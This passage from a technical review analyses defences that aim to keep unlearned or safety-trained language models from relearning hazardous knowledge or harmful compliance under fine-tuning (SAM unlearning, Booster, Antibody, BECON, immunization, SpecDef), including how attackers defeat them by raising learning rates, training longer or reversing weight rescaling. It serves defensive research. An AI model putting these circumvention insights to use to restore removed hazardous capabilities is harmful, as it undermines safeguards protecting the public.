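Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In an idealized version with a constant gradient, that ratio is

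$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}}=1$$

for any positive $g$. Each step then moves the weight by the full learning rate, and the crossing takes about 100 steps at either slope. The plateau that delayed gradient descent a thousandfold has no effect.

Real Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, usually $10^{-8}$, so a gradient near that size would slow it. Noise matters more. The gradient from a random batch of data differs from the true gradient, and if the difference has standard deviation $s$, Adam's average progress per step is roughly

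$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+s^2}}.$$

With $s=0.1$, the steep slope still takes about 100 steps and the shallow one about 10,000. A plateau can therefore slow Adam if the useful gradient is small compared with the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise and the number of steps, but each step requires more computation.

An attacker using plain gradient descent could also cross the shallow plateau in 100 steps by using a learning rate of 10. But if the gradient rises to 1 at the far edge, the next step covers 10 units and may overshoot. The attacker would have to lower the learning rate as the surface steepens, an adjustment Adam makes automatically.

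It might seem that a small harmful gradient is bad news for the defender, because gradients are also small near a minimum of the harmful loss. Nguyen and colleagues answer with an inequality for strongly convex surfaces, where $L_*$ is the lowest possible loss:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2h_{\max}}\;\le\;L(\theta)-L_*\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2h_{\min}}.$$

With a gradient of 0.001 and a smallest curvature of 1, the loss is within 0.0000005 of its minimum. With the same gradient and a smallest curvature of one millionth, the loss can be as much as 0.5 above its minimum. On such a surface, a plateau at high loss requires very low curvature in at least one direction.

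Other optimizers, such as Newton's method, use curvature directly. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which makes steps longer in flat directions and shorter in sharply curved ones. It solves the quadratic example in one step at any condition number. On other surfaces it is fast only near a minimum, where the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the error before it. The constant depends on the smallest curvature and on how quickly the Hessian changes from place to place. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender could try to make the Hessian change quickly, which would weaken this guarantee too.

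For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has about $6\times10^{19}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only its diagonal, the curvature for each weight taken separately. This works on the quadratic above, where each direction corresponds to one weight. If we rotate the same surface by 45 degrees, its Hessian at a condition number of 100 becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

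Both diagonal entries are now equal, so rescaling each weight by its own curvature leaves the condition number at 100. Adam has the same limitation, since it also rescales each weight separately.

Muon, a newer optimizer, splits the averaged gradient for each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size, so a uniformly small gradient does not shrink its steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that high curvature should slow it anyway, because the known bound on its average gradient grows with the square root of the largest curvature. That is also an upper bound, so it does not show that Muon must be slow. They leave Adam out of their main analysis on the grounds that adaptive methods have worse guaranteed rates than Nesterov's. But the plateau example shows that an optimizer with a worse guarantee can be far faster on a particular surface.

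### What a defender could change

In these results, five properties of the loss surface affect how many training steps recovery takes: bad local minima, the starting distance, the largest curvature, the condition number and the size of the gradient. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues assess several ways to slow training and find only increased curvature promising.

Ideally, a defender would leave the model at a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is high but rises in every direction, so gradient descent stops there. According to the work that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues review, such points are rare in deep networks, may not always exist, and are computationally intractable to find. An attacker could also escape one by adding random noise to the updates.

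The effect of the starting distance depends on the surface. The first bound grows with the square of the distance, Nesterov's bound grows in proportion to it, and a plateau twice as wide takes twice as long to cross. Distance matters much less in a bowl, because each step removes a fixed share of the distance that remains. In the quadratic example with a condition number of 10, starting ten times further away adds only 22 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that a defender can add much distance, since pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. They add that gradient-ascent methods designed to increase the distance have proved ineffective.

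To make recovery take more steps, the defender has to raise curvature in some directions while leaving it low in others that the attacker needs, which increases the condition number. Raising curvature equally in every direction need not add steps, because the attacker can compensate with a proportionally smaller learning rate.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also rely on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They report that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$. A very small update can disappear when the computer rounds the new weight, so an attacker may make no progress if high curvature forces them to use such a low rate. The researchers' defence, SpecDef, aims to force rates this low. The standard bounds assume exact arithmetic, so they do not capture this effect.

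Low curvature alone has the same weakness as uniformly high curvature: the attacker can compensate by changing the learning rate, in this case by raising it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues accept that flatness can slow training when other, steeper directions prevent the attacker from raising the learning rate. Steep directions in the loss on general text could limit the learning rate in a similar way, because the attacker also wants to keep the model's general abilities. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider the protection from flatness fragile, however, because an attacker can sharpen the flat directions again.

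Nguyen and colleagues propose training for a plateau, where gradients are small, together with a high condition number. Against gradient descent, the plateau makes each step short, and the steep direction that comes with a high condition number stops the attacker from compensating with a larger learning rate. Against Adam, the plateau's effect depends on gradient noise, as the example above showed. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues dismiss the idea of deliberately making gradients noisy to strengthen the defence, citing earlier research in which attackers easily overcame defences that obscured gradients.

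### The same function on a different surface

A defender can change slope and curvature without changing anything the model does. Consider a model with two weights that multiplies its input by $ab$. Suppose that the released model has $ab=1$, and that the removed capability requires $ab=2$. For an input of 1, the harmful loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-2)^2.$$

Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves the product, and therefore every output, the same. Researchers call such a change a function-preserving reparameterization. At any point where $ab=1$, the Hessian of this loss is

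$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&0\\0&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $a=b=1$, both curvatures and the condition number are 1. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the curvatures are 0.01 and 100, and the condition number is 10,000. The length of the gradient also rises, from about 1.4 to 10. Measured sharpness therefore depends on how the model is parameterized as well as on the function it computes.

The rescaling can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent from $a=b=1$ takes about 130 steps to move the product 99 per cent of the way from 1 to 2. From the rescaled weights, it reaches 2.0002 in a single step, because the steep direction is also the one that moves the product toward 2. At a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent takes three steps from the original weights but diverges from the rescaled ones. A defender who tested only the higher rate would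 wrongly conclude that the rescaling had made recovery impossible.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use function-preserving changes to show that the amount of information left in the weights does not determine how long recovery takes. Rescaling the weights changes the number of recovery steps by a factor of more than 100, even though the weights hold the same information about the removed capability. They also construct a case in which a model recovers in one step although its training excluded the relevant dataset. The rescaling is as easy to reverse as to apply, so anyone who downloads the weights can undo it by rescaling them again before training.

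## Does a flat loss surface slow recovery?

Flatness helps a defender only where the harmful loss is high. The loss then stays high under small changes to the weights, so the first steps of relearning should achieve little. If the harmful loss is low and flat around the released weights, the model has the capability and keeps it when the weights change a little. Training for a high, flat region has slowed short relearning runs in several experiments, but the delay largely disappears when the attacker trains for longer or uses a larger learning rate.

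It also matters which loss is flat. The attacker descends the harmful loss, but unlearning methods based on flatness usually flatten the forget loss, which the developer minimizes. In gradient difference, the forget loss is the harmful loss with the opposite sign, so flattening one flattens the other. In NPO, flattening the forget loss may not flatten the harmful loss, because the factor $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ in the forget loss's gradient shrinks as the model forgets. For example, with $\beta=0.02$ and a 300-token passage whose loss has risen by 1 per token, the factor is about 0.005, so the forget loss looks almost flat even if the harmful loss is still steep.

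### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021 to help models do well on new data, by steering training towards flat regions of the ordinary training loss. Fan and colleagues apply it to the forget loss. They treat relearning as a change $\delta$ to the weights, which the attacker chooses to raise the forget loss as much as possible. The length of the change cannot exceed a radius $\rho$. The developer then solves

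$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta\,|\,D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\,|\,D_r).$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so SAM replaces the forget loss near $\theta$ with a straight-line approximation:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\ell_f(\theta).$$

Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient raises this expression most, so the worst case is

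$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert}.$$

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the approximation leaves a forget loss with a penalty on its slope:

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

With $\rho=0.01$ and a gradient of length 2, for example, the penalty is 0.02.

Differentiating the penalty brings in curvature, because the gradient of $\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ is $Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v$ is the unit vector along its gradient. Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives $Hv$ towards zero, but the formula supports only a weaker claim. Where the penalized forget loss has zero gradient, $\nabla\ell_f=-\rho Hv$, so the curvature along the gradient of the forget loss is small only if that gradient is small compared with $\rho$.

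At each step, the algorithm computes the forget gradient, temporarily moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it, and computes the forget gradient again. It then undoes the move and updates the weights with this second gradient and the retain gradient. The temporary move imitates one small step of relearning. This procedure requires one extra gradient calculation on the forget data per step and never computes the Hessian.

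Besides flattening the loss surface, SAM combined with NPO concentrates training on the passages that a small change to the weights would restore. If SAM's temporary move brings a forgotten passage partly back, the factor in NPO's gradient grows and training raises the loss on that passage again. In the example of 300 tokens, a move that undid half of the rise in loss would multiply the factor by about 19. The combination may also leave these passages with a higher harmful loss than plain NPO does.

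### Other ways to smooth the forget loss

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four alternatives. Gradient penalty adds the term $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ to the forget loss directly. Curvature regularization instead penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short distance $\mu$:

$$\gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

A steep ramp with constant slope adds nothing to this penalty, although an attacker could descend it quickly.

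Randomized smoothing averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The effects of slope cancel, so to second order the average differs from the loss at the original weights by $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The method therefore acts on billions of directions, whereas SAM acts mainly on the steepest one. Fan and colleagues drew only three random changes per step, so their estimate of the average was rough.

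Weight averaging keeps the loss function unchanged and averages the weights from several steps late in the unlearning run, in this case every five steps starting at step 100 of 125.

### Results on hazardous biology

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, with NPO as the unlearning method and the WMDP biology questions as the test. Fan and colleagues report unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy, so guessing scores 0.75 and the original model scores about 0.36. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on samples from the forget set and averaged the results over five random selections.

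| Method | MMLU accuracy | Effectiveness before relearning | After 20 samples | After 40 samples | After 60 samples | After 20 samples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
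| NPO with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Columns that do not mention epochs show results after one epoch (one pass through the training data). SAM was best or joint best in every relearning test. After 20 samples, accuracy on the biology questions had risen from 26 to 30 per cent with SAM and to 43 per cent without it. After 60 samples, the figures were 55 and 63 per cent, so even with SAM the model had regained about three quarters of the accuracy it lost in unlearning. Each run processed at most 60 samples in total, and so made at most 60 updates.

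In both of the last two columns, the model processed 60 samples in total, either 60 different samples or 20 samples repeated three times. For plain NPO, this made no difference. With SAM, the 60 different samples restored much more, so an attacker with more data would face a weaker defence.

SAM lowered the MMLU score by two points, a small drop compared with the one caused by NPO itself, since Li and colleagues measured 58.1 per cent for the original Zephyr. SAM also helped other unlearning methods. With gradient difference, effectiveness after 20 samples rose from 0.45 to 0.65. With RMU, which kept MMLU at 57 per cent, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.42. Fan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the fact that RMU updates three layers, while relearning can change all of them. Extending SAM's temporary move from those three layers to the first seven made RMU somewhat more robust.

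SAM also helped when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on data from outside the forget set. After fine-tuning on 60 news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews, models unlearned with SAM kept more of the unlearning than models unlearned without it.

Fan and colleagues varied SAM's radius on a different task, in which a 7-billion-parameter model had to forget the Harry Potter books from the MUSE benchmark. The original model scored 99.6 for verbatim recall. After relearning, the score was 67.5 without SAM, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. The score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 35.5 at 0.01 to 23.9 at 0.1. Fan and colleagues write that the largest radius prevents effective forgetting, but recall before relearning was zero at every radius.

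These experiments do not establish that flatness caused the delay. Before relearning, all the Zephyr models scored close to guessing, and a multiple-choice test cannot measure forgetting beyond that point, so the SAM models may have started with a higher harmful loss. Luo and colleagues found that relearning takes longer after longer suppression, even without any attempt to flatten the loss surface. A fairer control would train a model with plain NPO until its harmful loss matched that of the SAM model, then compare relearning.

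### Defences that leave harmful training little gradient

Another group of defences works on the harmful loss directly. Most of them protect a model's refusals and leave the knowledge in the weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the loss on this data is the alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$. The harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the training loss on similar requests paired with compliant answers. Researchers then fine-tune the model on harmful data and ask it 699 malicious questions. A moderation model checks the answers, and researchers report the percentage it flags as the harmful score.

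Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version in *Booster*. To the alignment loss they add a multiple of

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right),$$

which is the amount by which one small step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. The straight-line approximation turns this into $\rho\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\rVert$, the same kind of slope penalty as in SAM. Unlike the SAM objective, however, Booster's penalty ignores height. A model that already complied with every request could have an equally small gradient. Only the alignment loss keeps the harmful loss high, by training the model to refuse.

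Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, look for the model with the lowest alignment loss among those in a flat region of the harmful loss. They define sharpness as the gap between the harmful loss at $\theta$ and its lowest value within a distance $\rho$. Since they estimate that lowest value with a single step, the penalty is the same as Booster's. The difference is that its strength changes during training. Their theorem gives the update closest to the alignment gradient that still reduces sharpness by a required amount $a_t$. Writing $g_a$ for the alignment gradient and $g_s$ for the gradient of the sharpness, the update direction is

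$$g_a+\lambda_t\,g_s,\qquad \lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{a_t-g_s^\top g_a}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\right\}.$$

If training on refusals already reduces sharpness enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero and the update is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of the sharpness gradient to reach that reduction. With a constant $\lambda_t$, the method becomes Booster. The theorem specifies how to train the model but doesn't give a minimum number of steps an attacker would need.

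The same paper has a result for fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. If the harmful gradients are negligible, each update comes almost entirely from the harmless examples and barely changes the loss on harmful requests that are unlike them. But small gradients add up over many updates, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Antibody therefore has a second stage, which gives a training example less weight when the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the supplied answer. This stage works only if the company that owns the model runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

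In the standard test, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The harmful score was 23.9 per cent without a defence and 13.0 per cent with the flatness term alone. Weighting the examples lowered it to 4.4 per cent, and a third component, which trains the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful step, lowered it to 1.2 per cent. Booster, the older method, scored 9.1 per cent on the same test, so the adaptive flatness term alone did no better.

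### Plateau promotion

Several of the same researchers developed the plateau training introduced in the previous section. Their algorithm, BECON, again penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one small harmful step, but Nguyen and colleagues weight each harmful example $i$ in proportion to $e^{\Delta_i/\tau}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in its loss after that step and $\tau$ is a positive constant. Without the weights, the average drop could be small even if a few examples were easy to relearn. BECON is also designed to raise the condition number.

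Their theorem gives a lower bound on how far the harmful loss remains above its minimum after a given number of attack steps. The bound is the initial gap, shrunk at each step by a factor that depends on the condition number, minus a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's route. The amount subtracted grows with the learning rate. Like the simpler bound in the previous section, this one is useful only if the gradient stays small along the whole route.

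On the standard test with mathematics problems, BECON reached a harmful score of 3.7 per cent. The plateau term alone scored 8.9 per cent in one comparison and 10.4 in another, about the same as Booster. On two other datasets, its score was also within 1.3 points of Booster's. The example weights therefore seem to add little, and the improvement over Booster came mainly from combining the plateau with the condition-number term.

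Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO and tested it on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. After three epochs of relearning, unlearning effectiveness stayed at 0.74 with BECON but fell to 0.49 with plain NPO. After relearning on 60 samples, the scores were 0.64 and 0.37. Fan and colleagues also reported 0.37 for plain NPO after 60 samples, and 0.45 for NPO with SAM. This suggests that BECON is the stronger defence, although the two groups used different settings. At four samples per update, one pass through 60 samples is only 15 updates. These results cover only unlearning effectiveness, not how much general ability the model lost.

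### Longer training and larger learning rates

In a harder test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only, using the AdamW optimizer. They varied the number of epochs with the learning rate fixed at $10^{-5}$, and varied the learning rate with the number of epochs fixed at five. The table lists some of these runs in order of learning rate times number of epochs, scaled so that the first run equals 1.

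| Learning rate | Epochs | Learning rate × epochs, relative to the first run | Harmful score with BECON (%) | Harmful score with Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 4 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| 0.00005 | 5 | 5 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 10 | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 10 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

The harmful score depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. Fifty epochs at the lowest rate and five epochs at ten times that rate gave nearly the same result, so an attacker who raises the learning rate tenfold needs about a tenth of the steps. This fits the plateau example in the previous section, where Adam's speed depended mainly on the learning rate.

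Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Most of these scores come from a single run. The comparison also has no undefended model, so the length of the delay cannot be determined from it. The earlier runs trained only low-rank adapters, but Nguyen and colleagues also tried updating all the weights. With 100 harmful examples, the score stayed below 6 per cent, but they trained for at most five epochs and at learning rates no higher than $10^{-5}$, and the adapter runs had also shown little harm at those settings.

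Protecting the model with BECON lowered its MMLU score from 45.7 to 45.1 per cent. Its scores fell more on tests of science questions and everyday reasoning, by 4.6 and 3.7 points respectively. The protected model could still be fine-tuned on harmless tasks, though it learned mathematics problems slightly less well than the unprotected model and news classification slightly better.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested SAM against longer relearning in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearned sets of facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then retrained the model on four fifths of those facts for 100 epochs. They tested it on the remaining fifth and recorded its highest accuracy after smoothing out brief fluctuations.

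| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, without SAM (%) | Cybersecurity, with SAM (%) | Biology, without SAM (%) | Biology, with SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) filters out of each unlearning update the directions that many texts share. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity and 64.0 per cent on biology. With NPO, all of the cybersecurity knowledge and most of the biology knowledge came back, whether or not the developer had used SAM.

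Xiao and colleagues call SAM's gains limited and inconsistent, and the table largely supports this. Adding SAM to MLP Breaking with CIR cut recovery on cybersecurity from 37.2 to 28.5 per cent without lowering the MMLU score, which was better than the 31.6 per cent that their own method achieved on the same base. On biology, the same addition slightly increased recovery. SAM sharply lowered biology recovery for RMU with CIR, but the MMLU score fell from 63.7 to 57.2 per cent.

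The comparison may be unfair to SAM in some rows, because unlearning stopped at different points with and without it. On cybersecurity, plain NPO had raised the loss on general text by 58 per cent when it stopped, and NPO with SAM by only 10 per cent. More unlearning might have made the SAM version harder to reverse. Even so, SAM's clear advantage after 60 samples disappeared under longer training.

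### Flat in which directions?

Fan and colleagues support their account with plots of the harmful loss around each model, made by moving the weights along two random directions and measuring the loss. The loss changed sharply around the plain NPO model and was much flatter around all five smoothed models. Smoothing made little difference to the plots for the retain set.

Measuring the loss along a random direction reveals little about the direction an attacker takes. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random step of length $r$ typically moves only about $r/\sqrt d$ along any direction chosen in advance. For Zephyr's roughly 7.2 billion weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 85,000. If the harmful loss has a gradient of length 100, then on a linear estimate, moving 0.01 down the gradient lowers the loss by 1, while moving 0.01 in a random direction changes it by around 0.00001. A plot of the loss along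 the random direction would look flat. Larger random moves can reveal high curvature if it is common to many directions, but they can still miss a single steep path.

In a real example, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*) moved the weights of chat models in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests throughout a neighbourhood of the original weights, which the paper calls a safety basin, and refusals broke down abruptly outside it. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples still took the same models out of the basin.

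Nguyen and colleagues measure the basin with VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin over random changes to its weights. BECON scored 31.8 and Booster 18.8, which they interpret as a stronger local barrier in BECON. But after they fine-tuned both models on harmful data, the harmful scores were almost the same. At least in this comparison, the model that was more robust to random weight changes was not much more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

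SAM, Booster and BECON do better than a random plot because they train against a step along the gradient itself. But they cover only one gradient, calculated on the developer's data at the developer's weights. An attacker's data may have a different gradient, and Yoon and colleagues showed that training on even unrelated sentences can restore forgotten answers. The attacker can also change the slope by rescaling the weights, as in the two-weight example from the previous section.

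### How far does an attack move the weights?

A region of high harmful loss can delay an attacker only while the weights are inside it. Any guarantee SAM gives covers a distance $\rho$, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. Fan and colleagues do not report how far relearning moved the weights, but the distance can be roughly estimated from the optimizer's update rule.

With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a gradient of length 1, the attacker would need 1,000 steps to travel 0.01. AdamW goes much further, because its first full-sized step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. Across 7.2 billion weights the total distance is

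$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7.2\times10^{9}}\approx0.85,$$

or 85 times the radius. The real figure will be lower if many gradients are close to zero or if rounding cancels some of the updates, and training only an adapter changes the calculation. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, a single step takes the weights well outside the region that SAM trained on.

The protection that Fan and colleagues measured must therefore have come from an effect that extends beyond SAM's radius. The surface may stay flat much further out than SAM requires, or SAM may raise the harmful loss so much that the attacker has more to undo. Extending the protection with a larger radius would be difficult. The radius would have to be more than 0.8 to cover one full AdamW step, and at 0.1 the Harry Potter model had already lost a third of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

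## Does a sharp or badly conditioned loss surface slow recovery?

A defender can make the harmful loss very steep in some directions instead of flattening it. Training then becomes unstable at ordinary learning rates, and a rate low enough to be stable makes little progress in the flatter directions, as in the earlier quadratic example. Researchers have slowed the retraining of image classifiers this way, at least under plain gradient descent. In language models, the main method of this kind usually makes training collapse rather than slow down, and a mild version can speed up recovery.

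### Bad conditioning for one task only

Zheng and colleagues aim for a model that is hard to train on a harmful task but easy to train on others, which they call an immunized model. They study linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the released model and trains only a new linear classifier on its outputs. In their theory, the released model is a single square matrix $\theta$ that turns inputs into features. If the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful inputs and the classifier $w$ minimizes the squared error $\lVert X_H\theta w-Y\rVert^2$, the Hessian for $w$ is, up to a constant factor,

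$$\theta^\top K_H\,\theta,\qquad K_H=X_H^\top X_H.$$

The matrix $K_H$ describes how widely the harmful inputs spread in each direction, and $K_P$ does the same for the pretraining data. The model is immunized if

$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_H\theta)\gg\kappa(K_H),\qquad \kappa(\theta^\top K_P\theta)\le\kappa(K_P),$$

and it still does well on the pretraining task. The right-hand sides are the condition numbers for a classifier trained directly on the inputs.

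Suppose two input features have $K_P=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $K_H=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. Both condition numbers are 4. Doubling the second feature lowers the pretraining task's condition number to 1 and raises the harmful task's to 16. If the two matrices were identical, every $\theta$ would give both tasks the same condition number, so immunization would be impossible. The defence depends on the harmful data being spread differently from the data the developer wants to keep usable.

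Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. If $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of a task's Hessian, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of all the squared singular values, the penalties are

$$R_{\text{well}}=\tfrac12\big(\sigma_{\max}^2-\overline{\sigma^2}\big),\qquad R_{\text{ill}}=\frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2}-\sigma_{\min}^2}.$$

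The first penalty applies to the pretraining task and is zero when all the singular values are equal. A small step that reduces it shrinks the largest singular value and enlarges the rest. The second penalty applies to the harmful task, and a small step that reduces it shrinks the smallest singular value and enlarges the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that, when each penalty is used alone, the first lowers the condition number and the second raises it. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover both penalties and the training loss together.

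With a linear model and house-price data, the method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and divided the useful task's by about the same factor. The second penalty alone raised both, by factors of 90 and 72, so the first penalty keeps the useful task easy to train.

The experiments on deep networks started from two image classifiers, ResNet18 (a convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer), both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stand-in for the harmful task was recognizing either car models (Stanford Cars) or the country where a photograph was taken (Country211).

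| Network | Harmful task | Harmful condition number multiplied by | ImageNet condition number multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT | Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT | Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

Linear probes learned to recognize cars more slowly on the immunized networks than on those from the other methods tested. However, the increases in condition number are modest. When the condition number rises by a factor of 2.4, the standard bound on the number of steps also rises by 2.4 for gradient descent, but only by about 1.5 for an accelerated method. Even the factor of 20.9 raises the accelerated method's bound by only 4.6. The condition number estimates also come from groups of 100 images, so each covers at most 100 directions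 of the feature space.

Linear probing is a weak test for a released model, because an attacker who holds the weights can train all of them. Fitting a linear probe with squared error doesn't require gradient descent, since the attacker can find the best linear classifier by solving a set of linear equations. A high condition number makes that solution more sensitive to rounding error but adds no training steps.

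### Measuring delay as accumulated error

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, also use the condition number, but they build their method around a measure of relearning. They retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its remaining error over the whole run:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi_*\big],$$

where $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ rounds of training and $\Phi_*$ is the lowest achievable error. For image classifiers, they sum the error rate over 100 epochs, so a score of 45 corresponds to an average error of about 45 per cent.

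The score combines how much the model has forgotten with how slowly it relearns. A model whose error is 90 per cent for 10 epochs and then zero scores 9, and so does one whose error is 30 per cent for 30 epochs and then zero. An attacker who needs an error below 10 per cent would have to train the second model for three times as long.

For convex losses, Tran and Woo connect the score to the condition number. If each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining loss gap by at most $1-1/\kappa$, the gaps over the whole run add up to at most

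$$\kappa\,\big(L(\theta_0)-L_*\big).$$

They conclude that a defender should raise both the condition number and the loss on the forget set. But this bound, like the earlier ones, is only an upper limit on the delay.

Their unlearning method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, trains on the retain set and can add a small amount of gradient ascent on the forget set. At every step, it also mixes the weights with newly drawn random ones:

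$$\theta\leftarrow\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0.9999 or 0.99999, depending on the dataset. In effect, the formula shrinks all the weights slightly, as weight decay does, and adds a little noise. Tran and Woo reason that untrained networks have high condition numbers, so moving the weights back towards a random starting point should make relearning harder.

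They also argue that enough repetitions would turn the weights into a fresh random initialization, but the random draws are independent and mostly cancel. With $\alpha=0.9999$ and no other training, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise would settle at about 0.7 per cent of that in a fresh initialization. The mixing is therefore mostly weight decay, so any delay could come from erasing old weights, regardless of how the condition number changes.

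Tran and Woo tested the method on ResNet50 and ViT classifiers with the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In one test, they tried to make ResNet50 forget a random 30 per cent of TinyImageNet. The version with noise and decay differed from a retrained reference by an average of 2.4 percentage points across four measures of accuracy and privacy. The difference was 5.0 points for continued training on the retain set alone, and 11.5 for SalUn, which alters only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

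Their method also had high delay scores in most settings. In one comparison, the reference model, which was retrained without ever seeing the removed data, scored 44.9, and a model that had only continued training on the retain set scored 4.3. The reference had the highest score in nearly every setting, so the method generally brought classifiers closer to the reference but did not make them slower to train than it. SalUn also scored well on delay, but its accuracy on the retained TinyImageNet images was 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the reference.

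The advantage disappeared with the Adam optimizer, which Tran and Woo used to retrain Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after removing nudity from it. Adding noise and decay lowered the delay score from 538 to 524 for ESD, an existing unlearning method, and from 530 to 525 for SalUn. Tran and Woo conclude that resisting retraining with Adam will require different methods.

### Raising curvature without changing the output

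Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested their defence, SpecDef, mainly against AdamW. It applies the function-preserving rescaling described earlier to whole weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ rotate vectors and $\Sigma$ stretches them along perpendicular directions. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a chosen number $m$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and $W$ into $\tilde W$. It then inserts a new layer directly afterwards, with the matrix

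$$C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top,$$
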